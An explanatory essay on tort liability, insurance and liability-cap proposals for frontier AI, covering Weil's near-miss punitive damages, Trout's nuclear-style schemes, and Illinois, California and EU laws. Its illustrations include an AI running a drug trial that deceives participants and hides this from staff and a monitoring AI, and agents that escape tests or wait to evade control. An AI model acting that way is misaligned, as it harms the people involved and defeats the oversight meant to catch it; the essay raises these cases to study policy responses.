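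*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes strict liability for advanced AI, compulsory insurance, and punitive damages when a developer causes harm it can pay for and that harm reveals a risk of harm it couldn't pay for. Harvard College (2026) advertised a February 2026 talk by Weil on the same three measures, with the required insurance rising as a model's capabilities become more dangerous.

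### A drug trial that goes wrong

Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky new drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. It hides this from the staff and from a second AI system meant to monitor it. The drug then makes the participants ill, and they sue.

Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives an example in which a company's AI system, trying to finish a clinical trial, causes 100 participants $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The company never wanted this, and it was lucky that the system aimed only to finish one trial. A system with larger goals might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected harm of $2 billion.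 Each participant therefore receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

This version charges the company the right amount only if a lawsuit like this was bound to happen. If the chance was one in five, the company would have expected to pay $0.4 billion for creating a $2 billion risk. Damages therefore have to be higher when near misses are less likely, as they do when victims often fail to prove their case.

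A near miss in Weil's sense can still be terrible. The railway station attack killed sixty people, but the company could pay the $1.6 billion in damages, and the attack might reveal that the same model could help someone kill a million.

### The sums for the invented developer

Let P be the chance of a catastrophe, U the part of the harm that no court could collect, and s the chance of a related near miss. To carry the whole risk, punitive damages in the near-miss case must be

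D = P·U / s

A hypothetical developer is worth $100 billion, and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. If that happened, $900 billion would go unpaid, so the company is imposing $9 billion of expected harm that liability after the disaster can't make it pay for.

Suppose a related smaller harm has a 20 percent chance of happening. Damages of $45 billion if it happens would charge the company for the whole risk, and the company could pay them. If the chance is only 2 percent, the damages would have to be $450 billion, which it couldn't pay. The lowest chance at which it could pay is 9 percent, where the damages equal everything the company has.

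In the earlier example, spending $4 billion on care cut the chance of disaster by four-fifths. The table is based on the assumption that it cuts the chance of a near miss by the same fraction. The savings include the $0.8 billion that the care already saved in ordinary damages.

| Chance of a near miss without the care | Damages needed | Can the company pay? | What the care saves the company | Does it buy the care? |
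|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | $45 billion | Yes | $8 billion | Yes |
| 9 percent | $100 billion | Only just | $8 billion | Yes |
| 2 percent | $450 billion | No | $2.4 billion | No |

In the first two rows, the care is worth as much to the company as to society. When the chance is below 9 percent, the company pays for only part of the risk, but it would still buy the care at any chance above 4 percent.

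The result depends heavily on the company's size. A company worth $20 billion would leave $980 billion in damages unpaid, and near-miss damages could cover the whole risk only if the chance of a near miss were at least 49 percent.

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, expresses the same limit as a ratio. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest amount anyone can insure. If there are only ten, he thinks punitive damages probably won't deter the most extreme risks.

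In the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan says American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that price, human extinction would cost $80 quadrillion for eight billion lives, and even a one-in-a-million chance of it would be an expected harm of $80 billion. A $100 billion company could pay for that risk only if a near miss had at least an 80 percent chance of coming first.

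### If the company prevents only the small harm

These calculations all assume that the same precautions reduce both harms. But preventing only the near miss might be cheaper for a company. For example, it could block an amateur's clumsy questions about toxic gas while leaving the model just as useful to a trained chemist.

Suppose the cheap measure costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a near miss from 20 percent to 4 percent, while the chance of a catastrophe stays at 1 percent. If juries still award $45 billion, the company saves $7.2 billion in expected liability. A jury that understands what happened should award $225 billion, but the company can lose only $100 billion, so it still saves $5 billion. Either way, after the measure's cost, the company gains at least the $4 billion it would gain from real care, which saves $8 billion and costs $4 billion. Once it has taken the cheap measure,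 it gains nothing by also paying for real care.

Weil told Filan that this worries him. He would award higher damages when preventing the small harm would also have made the large one less likely. A system that deceives its monitor would then lead to higher damages than one that gets a dosage wrong. This directs the penalty to the right kind of incident, but the court has to estimate how a precaution affects the likelihood of two harms, one of which has never happened.

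### Strict liability for frontier AI

Weil wants strict liability because he thinks victims would rarely win a negligence case. They would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe. A court would also be unlikely to ask whether the developer should have built the model at all. Similarly, after a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, not whether she should have made the trip.

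A developer that must pay regardless of fault has a reason to look for precautions that no rival has thought of yet, and to delay a release when the known precautions aren't good enough.

Strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) argues that frontier training meets this test. Few companies train models with more than 10^26 operations, and he finds it hard to deny the danger of a system that could do $500 million of damage and that nobody knows how to make safe.

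A court could accept this without changing the doctrine, but courts seldom add to the list of activities that carry strict liability. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts also usually refuse to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for a dangerous object once the manufacturer has sold it. That could matter most for a developer that publishes its model weights, since it gives up control of the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers keeps control of it, so it seems more like the owner of a tiger.

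A more basic objection is that strict liability could make developers pay for other people's misuse. In the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a digital wallet and empties it. A fully general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, even though it did nothing wrong and the same lessons helped thousands of honest students. The developer earns only subscription fees for those benefits, so strict liability could lead it to offer less.

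Weil answers this kind of objection by arguing that governments should subsidise the benefits directly and still charge for the risks. That would work if officials could tell which models deserve a subsidy, but Weil's own case for liability rests partly on doubts about what officials know.

Ramakrishnan prefers to repair negligence law. If a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This rule would help the participants in Weil's drug trial and would not affect the programming tutor. But it would give developers little reason to invent new precautions, because a company that proved it had taken reasonable care could still win.

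Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that even if strict liability makes AI safer, it can leave potential victims worse off when it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth to them. This is a good reason for caution about strict liability for everyday injuries, but it has less force for a disaster that no insurer could cover under any rule.

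### Insurance that rises with capability

Weil would also stop a developer from deploying a dangerous model until it had enough insurance. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the model could do and set the amount of cover. The developer would then have to find an insurer that would sell it a policy it could afford, or raise enough money from investors to cover the risk itself.

Weil sees mandatory insurance as a better version of a licence. The official has to choose an amount of cover, and the insurer risks its own money when it decides whether the model is safe enough. Insurance also helps when a company's managers don't believe in catastrophic risk. The threat of damages won't frighten them, but they would still need to convince an insurer. Weil admits that the requirement is partly a rule imposed before any harm occurs.

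It is hard to choose how much insurance to require. He told Filan that policies now tend to stop at about $10 billion. Requiring $1 trillion of cover for the invented model would amount to a ban, because nobody would sell it. The developer could meet a $10 billion requirement, but that would lower the break-even chance of a near miss only from 9 percent to 8.9 percent.

Weil proposes using insurance to cover as much risk as the market can bear and punitive damages to deal with the rest. A developer that bought $100 billion of coverage would owe punitive damages only for risks above that amount.

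But California doesn't let insurers cover punitive damages. An insurer there would have no financial reason to consider the near-miss award, so it would base its premium only on harms up to the policy limit. A legislature that wanted insurers to police the larger risk would also have to change that rule.

### What courts would have to change

Punitive damages are the hardest part of the plan to fit into American law. States generally require malice or recklessness, and a developer that tested its model carefully but misjudged the danger has shown neither. Weil thinks this requirement makes little economic sense. Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, argued in 1998 that punitive damages should make up for cases in which an injurer escapes paying, regardless of the injurer's state of mind. Courts have not adopted their approach, and Weil told Filan that nobody should expect courts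 to adopt his proposal either.

The Constitution is a second obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. If the neighbour poisoned in July lost $100,000, nine times that would be $900,000, while an award based on the invented company's risk would be $45 billion. The ratio is less of a problem after the October attack, because $45 billion is about 28 times the $1.6 billion in damages.

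The Court has sometimes allowed much more. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000, and the lead opinion noted that the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions had it worked. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) limits how far this helps Weil. The Court said there that a jury may not punish a company for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and that the potential harm in the earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. A jury could therefore punish the company for the risk that the neighbour would die in July, but not for the risk to the million other people who might also have died, because they were not plaintiffs.

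A state legislature could drop the malice requirement. Weil thinks a statute might also ease the constitutional problem, since companies would know in advance what they could owe. But it isn't clear that advance notice would resolve the problem raised by the 2007 decision. A legislature might do better to create a penalty based on the risk and paid to the state, although the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

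The American Law Institute, whose summaries of injury law judges often consult, is unlikely to call for such changes. Its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* project, which began in October 2024, draws its principles from existing doctrine. Geistfeld is the project's reporter, and Ramakrishnan also works on it. Its members were still discussing a draft in June 2026, according to the Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

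Advocates have had more success turning the first part of Weil's plan into legislative language. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, declares frontier AI abnormally dangerous and makes its developers strictly liable. This liability applies only to catastrophes, such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage, so neither the neighbour nor the families from the railway station could use the act.

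The bill contains no near-miss damages and no duty to insure, so it has the same gap as Anthropic's 2024 proposal when a disaster costs more than the developer can pay. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that proposes preventing the development of superintelligence, goes further in one respect. It would apply strict liability to any harm from AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous, and would combine this with registration and official approval.

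### Can a jury put a number on it?

To award $45 billion, a jury has to decide that the chance of a catastrophe was 1 percent rather than 0.1 percent. Each side would call experts, and AI experts disagree widely about such probabilities.

Weil accepts that this estimate is hard to make but says every other policy needs it too. A regulator who orders a $4 billion precaution must also believe that the danger justifies the cost, and must decide before anything has gone wrong. A jury decides after seeing how the system failed, and it doesn't need to know which precaution would have worked. This reply works well against detailed regulation but less well against cheap measures such as incident reports, which can be worth having across a wide range of estimates of the danger.

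He also argues that individual juries can be wrong as long as they are right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. This argument fails when awards exceed what the company has. Suppose the true risk of catastrophe is 1 percent, nine juries in ten find no risk, and the tenth finds a 10 percent risk. The juries are right on average, but the tenth would award $450 billion and the company would pay at most $100 billion. The average payment would therefore be at most $10 billion, less than a quarter of the $45 billion average award.

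A fixed formula would make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson proposed one that increases damages with each item a system matches on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the list arbitrary because it counts every item equally and many are matters of degree. He would welcome a better formula and thinks a legislature could write one into law, but nobody has developed one yet.

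*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) doubts that the signal would be clear enough to change what companies do. The smaller harms that go with an uninsurable risk may also be hard to find. The paper proposes that the government charge developers for the risk in advance. This removes the need to wait for a near miss, but somebody must still estimate the risk.

### When nobody can sue

A near miss leads to damages only if somebody has suffered a loss and sues. In May, staff at the invented company noticed questions about toxic gas, but nobody had been hurt, so nobody could sue. Nobody could sue either if a company caught an agent trying to escape from a test and stopped it in time, though such an incident might reveal more about the danger than the July poisoning does.

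The 2026 attack on Hugging Face falls between a near miss and a catastrophe. Hugging Face could claim for any losses from the attack. If its defences had held, it would have had almost nothing to claim, even though the agents would have been just as dangerous. A public penalty could apply in such cases, but it would mean letting officials judge the risk before anyone is harmed.

When there are victims, one of them could receive a fortune. The neighbour would collect $45 billion for a week in hospital. If five people were poisoned, the court would have to divide that amount among them or award it in full to each, which would bankrupt the company. Weil would send part of the money to a fund for AI safety, but if the fund's share were too large, victims would have less reason to sue.

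Some catastrophes may give no warning, because a system that aimed to escape human control might wait until it was confident of success. Weil expects that other systems would try too early, or would have narrow goals and not care if they were caught. He told Filan that the plan doesn't strictly need any near misses, because a developer that expects one will take care to avoid it. This incentive depends on the developer expecting a near miss.

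### Gap-filler or centrepiece?

Van der Merwe and colleagues think liability should fill the gap until the United States regulates frontier AI, and should then support that regulation. Courts can adapt to a new case without waiting for an agency to update its rules, and companies may find it harder to influence many courts than one regulator. But if Van der Merwe and colleagues had to choose, they would probably choose regulation. Besides the problems of proving causation and collecting damages, a lawsuit can take years, and most claims settle, so courts get few chances to say what the law requires.

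They add that the companies most willing to release a model will tend to be those that most underestimate its danger. Liability does little to stop a company that sincerely believes it will never have to pay, but a testing rule applies regardless of what the company believes.

In his reply, published that August, Weil argues that liability should be the centrepiece because it deals directly with the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them. He says a legislature can announce the liability rules before the first case, so companies needn't wait years for the courts, and the insurance requirement can restrain overconfident companies. He concedes that both ideas need new legislation. Van der Merwe and colleagues also want legislatures to clarify the liability rules, so the two sides disagree less than the terms "gap-filler" and "centrepiece" suggest.

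Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that under negligence, a company may avoid studying its model's dangers because a worrying report could later help victims in court. They suggest that strict liability could remove this problem, since victims wouldn't need to prove that the company knew. Near-miss damages would bring it back. If the invented company had recorded an estimated 1 percent chance of catastrophe, a jury might award $45 billion. A rival that had never studied its model's dangers might persuade a jury that its risk was 0.01 percent and pay $450 million.

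A court could assume the worst about a company that hadn't tested, and an insurer could refuse to cover it, but both would need to know what proper testing looks like. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article centers on the general problem that society depends on developers to discover the dangers of their own models, while liability discourages them from looking and from telling anyone what they find. He concludes that the country urgently needs regulation that applies before harm occurs, with officials or neutral outside experts who can make sure that developers investigate. Such regulation would also help Weil's plan, because juries and insurers could use the results of those investigations.

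### Where Weil thinks liability fails

Weil (2024) acknowledges in *The limits of liability* that liability leaves gaps. Safety research benefits every company, including those that didn't pay for it, so each will do too little of it even if it expects to pay for its own disasters. Weil recommends prizes and public subsidies for that work. He also accepts that a company can't be held liable for speeding up the AI race by publishing details of its model.

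Developers might move to a country with weaker liability. They could still owe damages for harm they caused abroad, but a court can't easily collect from a company with no assets in its territory. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. Liability would also do little if governments took over the leading AI companies, since the law often shields governments from lawsuits and officials worry more about politics than damages.

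He would have regulators require some precautions directly, even while the companies remain private. Few companies could protect their model weights from a hostile state, however much they stood to lose, so he supports security rules and government help. If there were strong reasons to expect few near misses, he would also consider requiring approval before release, as regulators do for new drugs.

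## The case for limiting liability in return for safety duties

Weil would increase what a developer might owe, but supporters of a bargain would reduce it if the developer first accepted certain safety duties, such as buying insurance, publishing a safety plan or passing an outside inspection. In return, the developer would get a cap on the damages it can owe or a safe harbour, which protects it from some claims altogether.

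The public may give up less than it seems to by limiting liability. A company worth $100 billion can't pay $1 trillion in damages, so victims lose little if the law caps their claims at an amount above what the company has. They could be better off if they get guaranteed money or real precautions in exchange.

### How the nuclear bargain works

The best-known American example is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to encourage private investment in nuclear power. An operator needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build and run a reactor. The operator also takes on all liability for nuclear damage to the public, even if a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. After a severe release of radiation, it must also give up most of its legal defences.

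The money comes in layers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount for an accident at one reactor |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, in equal shares | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in all |
| Surcharge | The same owners | Up to 5 percent more, or about $0.75 billion |
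| Above the cap | Nobody, unless Congress approves it | Not set |

The industry's liability is therefore capped at about $16.3 billion. Owners pay their share of the second layer only after an accident, and at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so paying it in full would take more than six years.

The largest test so far was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, which the first layer covered easily. No American accident has required payments from the second layer.

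Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of insuring against the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. For a similar accident in the United States, the cap would be $47.8 billion, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate victims for damage above that amount.

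The cap also means that each operator would pay little in damages. The owner of a single reactor would pay at most $166 million toward the harm done by a meltdown at its own plant, the same as the owner of a single reactor on the other side of the country. The prospect of losing the reactor is also a strong reason for care, but most of the pressure to protect the neighbours has to come from sources other than damages, which in the nuclear industry are the licence, the insurers and the other operators.

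### A cap for AI disasters

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, adapts this scheme to frontier AI. He proposes a special rule for "critical AI occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Liability for them would be strict (victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness), exclusive (only the developer would owe them anything) and limited (the law would cap the total). The developer would have to carry insurance.

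Trout argues that a liability cap need not make companies less careful, because bankruptcy already limits what they pay. He says a legal cap well above a company's wealth, combined with compulsory insurance, puts more money at stake than unlimited liability does. He also thinks insurers would charge prohibitive premiums without a cap. Insurers prefer risks with a known maximum loss, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists among the classical tests of insurability. Exclusive liability helps for a related reason, because one disaster can't then lead to claims against the developer, the company that built an app on its model and every other firm in between.

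The hypothetical developer from earlier sections is worth $100 billion, and its model has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. Suppose the law caps its liability at $200 billion, a figure Trout uses as an example, and an insurer that can see its precautions covers the whole amount. A fair premium would be $2 billion without the precautions and $0.4 billion with them. The precautions would therefore save the developer $1.6 billion, twice as much as under ordinary liability but less than the $4 billion they cost.

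Trout argues that a cap much higher than $200 billion would produce little extra care and would mainly discourage companies from building models. That may be true of real precautions, but not of the invented ones. With a $200 billion cap, the developer would buy only the cheapest $200 million of care, which cuts the risk to 0.7 percent. The other $3.8 billion would cut it to 0.2 percent, but would pay for itself only if the cap were at least $760 billion. A legislator choosing a cap would need to know what the next precaution costs and how much it reduces the risk, and nobody has good figures for either.

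Finding $200 billion of cover would also be a problem, since policies now tend to stop at about $10 billion, according to Weil. A pool like the nuclear one could supply the rest. If ten developers shared the remaining $190 billion equally, each would owe $19 billion after a disaster, which a $100 billion company could pay. But the developer that caused the disaster would owe no more than its rivals, so the pool would weaken each developer's reason to be careful unless the developers monitored one another.

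Nuclear operators watch each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which Trout describes as an industry body that inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute passed them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. Trout expects AI insurers to play a similar part. They would have no long record of disasters to set prices from, so they would have to study how a disaster might happen and inspect developers. They would probably also pool their money, as nuclear insurers do, which would remove the usual worry that rivals will benefit from safety research they didn't pay for.

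AI developers may be harder to police this way. They compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they have reason to fear inspections by rivals. Nuclear insurers also work alongside a regulator that can refuse a licence, and Trout doesn't claim that insurance can replace regulation.

### The state as insurer of last resort

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also by Trout, proposes that the government insure developers, for a fee, against disasters that would cost more than any pool could pay. Anyone training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would pay the fee before each training run. If the fee matched the whole risk, the hypothetical developer would spend the $4 billion on precautions, because doing so would lower its fee by $8 billion.

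Trout thinks the government bears this risk already, because it couldn't refuse to help victims or rescue a vital industry after a disaster. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* raises the worry that a state scheme would let companies keep their profits while the public paid for losses, and so encourage them to take more risk. The fee is meant to prevent that, but to do so it has to depend on how careful the company is. The government once charged nuclear plants for its cover according to their maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to be careful once they had chosen a reactor. Trout criticises that scheme, yet he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power. That fee would have the same flaw unless it also reflected each developer's safeguards.

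To estimate the risk, the government would survey experts, including the developers, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The survey pays more for answers that are more common than the experts predicted. If 30 percent of experts put the danger above 1 percent, and the group had expected only 15 percent to do so, the experts who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, an expert who believes that most of the others are honest does best by being honest too.

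A developer with billions of dollars in fees at stake would still be tempted to lie, so the government could ignore a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee. The harder problem is that honest experts can all make the same mistake, and paying them for honesty won't correct it.

Trout would spend the fees on safety research, which companies tend to underfund. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would raise each project's total to

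(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the contributions. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, of which the state pays $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million alone, the state adds nothing. Research that many companies find useful therefore gets the most public money.

The scheme has an advantage over a promise to pay damages, even for a disaster that humanity wouldn't survive, because the developer would have paid its fee beforehand. No government could compensate anyone after such a disaster.

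### Illinois and the published plan

Illinois considered a much simpler bargain in 2026. Under SB 3444, a developer that had published a safety plan, followed it before release, and published a report on its tests at release would have been liable for a "critical harm" only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill required neither insurance nor a fund for victims.

The text from the Illinois General Assembly required only a "high-level summary" of how the developer tests for danger, reduces it, protects the model weights and watches for misuse. The developer had to state whether it would use outside testers, but it could say no. It also had to describe actions it "may take" if a model reached a danger threshold, but didn't have to promise any of them. Nobody outside the company would have judged whether the plan was good enough.

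A developer with a similar plan could also have qualified by agreeing to the European Union's requirements for general-purpose models, or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Testing could have produced useful information, since the agency would have been able to publish what it learned about released models. But the developer could have received protection without the agency finding its models safe.

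Suppose the railway station attack had killed or injured a hundred people, enough to count as a critical harm. If the company's plan promised a filter for questions about chemical weapons but the company never switched it on, the company would lose its protection. If it switched the filter off in April, a month after release, the families might have to prove recklessness, because the bill required the developer to follow its plan only "prior to the release".

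The threshold would also have produced an odd result, since a careless developer could have owed nothing for 100 victims but $1.98 billion for 99, at $20 million each.

Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI supported the bill. OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. The text fits that last aim, because a developer that complied with a similar law in another state would have complied in Illinois, and the act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

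The bill would still have left developers liable for smaller harms and for reckless conduct, so Anthropic overstated its effect by calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". But carelessness is much more common than recklessness and much easier to prove, so the families would have lost their most useful claim. The Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws, saw no reason for existing AI companies to face less liability than they do now.

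The bill never left committee. The Senate extended the committee's deadline three times and, on 22 May, sent the bill back to the committee that assigns bills for hearing, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Lawmakers passed the audit bill, SB 315, that same month. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Illinois therefore imposed stronger duties than SB 3444 would have, without giving up victims' claims.

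### How California's shield disappeared

California's SB 813 originally set a stricter condition, because someone other than the developer would check its work. Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured somebody, the certificate would be a complete defence to any claim except intentional misconduct. The bill covered ordinary injuries as well as catastrophes, and it protected both the developer and businesses that used the product.

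The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family couldn't sue the company or the developer. Such a business would do best not to investigate its product, since knowing of a danger might later help prove intent.

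The committee also worried that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. The attorney general couldn't change a certifier's plan, and each certifier would audit its own independence from the industry. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier itself.

A group of academics and other AI experts supported the bill because they thought independent specialists could revise standards faster than a government agency. That is a good argument for certification, but it doesn't explain why a certificate should block a lawsuit. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a company could already show a court that it had met a respected standard. That evidence would help the company if the standard was good, and the victim could still argue that the standard was poor.

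Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could overcome with evidence of carelessness. The change removed nearly all of the original protection, because a victim who sues for negligence already has to produce such evidence.

The final version, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, dropped even the presumption. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. A company can hire one to assess its model but doesn't have to, and the payment can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. SB 1047 would have treated a safety plan in much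 the same way.

### What each bargain rewards

The table applies these designs to the invented developer, which can spend $200 million on the cheapest precautions and $3.8 billion on the rest. It leaves out the customers the developer would lose after a disaster, which would happen under every design.

| Arrangement | Saving from the first $200 million of care | Saving from the other $3.8 billion | What it buys |
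|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary strict liability | $300 million | $500 million | The cheap care |
| $200 billion cap, with a premium that reflects care | $600 million | $1 billion | The cheap care |
| The same cap, with a flat premium | Nothing | Nothing | Neither |
| $10 billion policy priced by risk, and a pool of ten developers | $87 million | $145 million | Neither, unless the others insist |
| State fee that reflects the whole risk | $3 billion | $5 billion | Both |
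| Safe harbour for a published plan | Nothing, if the plan omits it | Nothing, if the plan omits it | Whatever the plan contains |

If liability is capped and insured, the insurer still has a financial reason to ask how dangerous the model is. A developer that finds a new precaution can show it to the insurer and pay a lower premium. Under a safe harbour like SB 3444's, a precaution that isn't in the developer's plan doesn't help it in a catastrophe case, except perhaps by giving it some protection against a charge of recklessness. Promising the precaution would add a risk, because the developer could lose the safe harbour by failing to keep the promise.

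A better safe harbour would let the state decide what the plan must contain, but the state could demand only so much. Under ordinary liability, the hypothetical developer spends $200 million on care and expects to pay $700 million in damages, so complete protection is worth at most $900 million to it. If meeting the conditions costs more than that, the developer will refuse them and remain under ordinary liability.

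A deal within that limit can still be worthwhile, since $900 million of well-chosen care is far more than the $200 million that liability alone would produce. But the limit doesn't apply if a legislature requires the care without offering anything in return.

### Clear duties and available insurance

Supporters reply that the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent in practice than in theory. A trial may come years after the decision that caused the harm, and a company that can't tell what a jury will consider reasonable may take too little care, as in Kolstad and colleagues' model. If a statute lists the precautions and protects anyone who takes them from liability, an engineer can tell her managers that skipping a required test would forfeit that protection.

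This is a good argument for clear duties. It supports limiting liability only if the duties are close to the right ones, because a developer that has met them has no further reason to look for dangers the legislature missed. SB 3444 would have limited liability without setting clear duties, since each developer would have written its own.

Supporters also argue that insurers will leave the market, or never enter it, if one disaster could bankrupt them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) credits the Price-Anderson Act with giving private insurers the confidence to cover nuclear plants. It suggests that a government that promises to pay for the largest AI losses could ask for security measures and openness in return.

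The nuclear record supports the first part of that claim better than it supports hopes of a large private market. The cap has kept insurers in the business for almost seventy years, but they cover no more of the danger than they did in 1979. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident that year, they had $140 million of cover available, or roughly $600 million in today's money. The most a nuclear site can buy now is $500 million. An AI scheme with a $200 billion cap would need nearly all of its money to come from sources other than private insurers.

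## What current laws and bills do before and after harm

The frontier AI laws that California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed add duties that apply before harm occurs, and mostly leave victims to seek compensation under older injury law. None of them caps a developer's liability the way the Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear operators. Congress has passed no frontier AI law, though its members have proposed several. The table shows the enacted measures as of early December 2026 and one failed European proposal.

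| Measure | Status | Duty before harm | Who can stop a model | What breaks the law when nobody is hurt | Liability after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety plan and follow it; report incidents within 15 days | Nobody, under this law | Not publishing or following the plan (up to $1 million per violation) | Existing injury law |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same, but with 72 hours to report | Nobody, under this law | Not publishing or following the plan (up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations) | Existing injury law |
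| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Publish a safety plan; pass through an outside audit every year | The law requires no approval for release | Not publishing a plan, or skipping the audit | Existing injury law |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents | The European Commission, where it is "necessary and appropriate" | Breaking any of these duties (up to 3 percent of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher) | Left to other laws |
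| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 | None | Nobody | Nothing | Strict liability for defective products, including software |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in 2025 | None | Nobody | Nothing | Would have made negligence easier to prove |

### Three states and a published plan

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around laws like those in California, New York and Illinois, which make developers adopt and publish safety plans. The three states differ mainly in how outsiders find out whether a company follows its plan. California relies on incident reports and whistleblowers. New York requires the reports sooner and is creating an office in its financial regulator to receive them, while Illinois requires an audit.

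The fines are too small to change much by themselves. The hypothetical developer from earlier sections would have to spend at least $200 million on useful precautions. It could drop them, break its own plan and still save money unless California proved about 200 violations. A proven violation would hurt the company more in a later lawsuit, where victims could use it as evidence of carelessness.

### Europe judges the safeguards too

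The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer has to assess and reduce that risk as well as complete paperwork, and the act sets no minimum number of possible victims. If the Commission examines a model and has a serious and substantiated concern, it can demand better safeguards. It can also restrict the model in Europe or order its withdrawal.

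A company with $10 billion in yearly sales could owe up to $300 million under these rules, more than the invented developer's cheapest precautions cost. But officials have to decide how much risk is too much, and in 2024 Anthropic doubted that they knew enough to do this. Europe partly addresses this with a code of practice, drafted by independent experts, that companies can follow to show they comply. The Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August, so it is too early to tell how strict it will be.

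The revised Product Liability Directive applies after harm. Suppose the railway station attack had happened in Berlin, with a model released after the new rules took effect. The families wouldn't have to prove the developer was careless, but they would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect helped cause the deaths. A court could order the developer to hand over evidence. If the technology made proof excessively difficult, the court could presume a defect or causal link that the families had shown to be likely. The attacker's crime wouldn't reduce what the developer owed.

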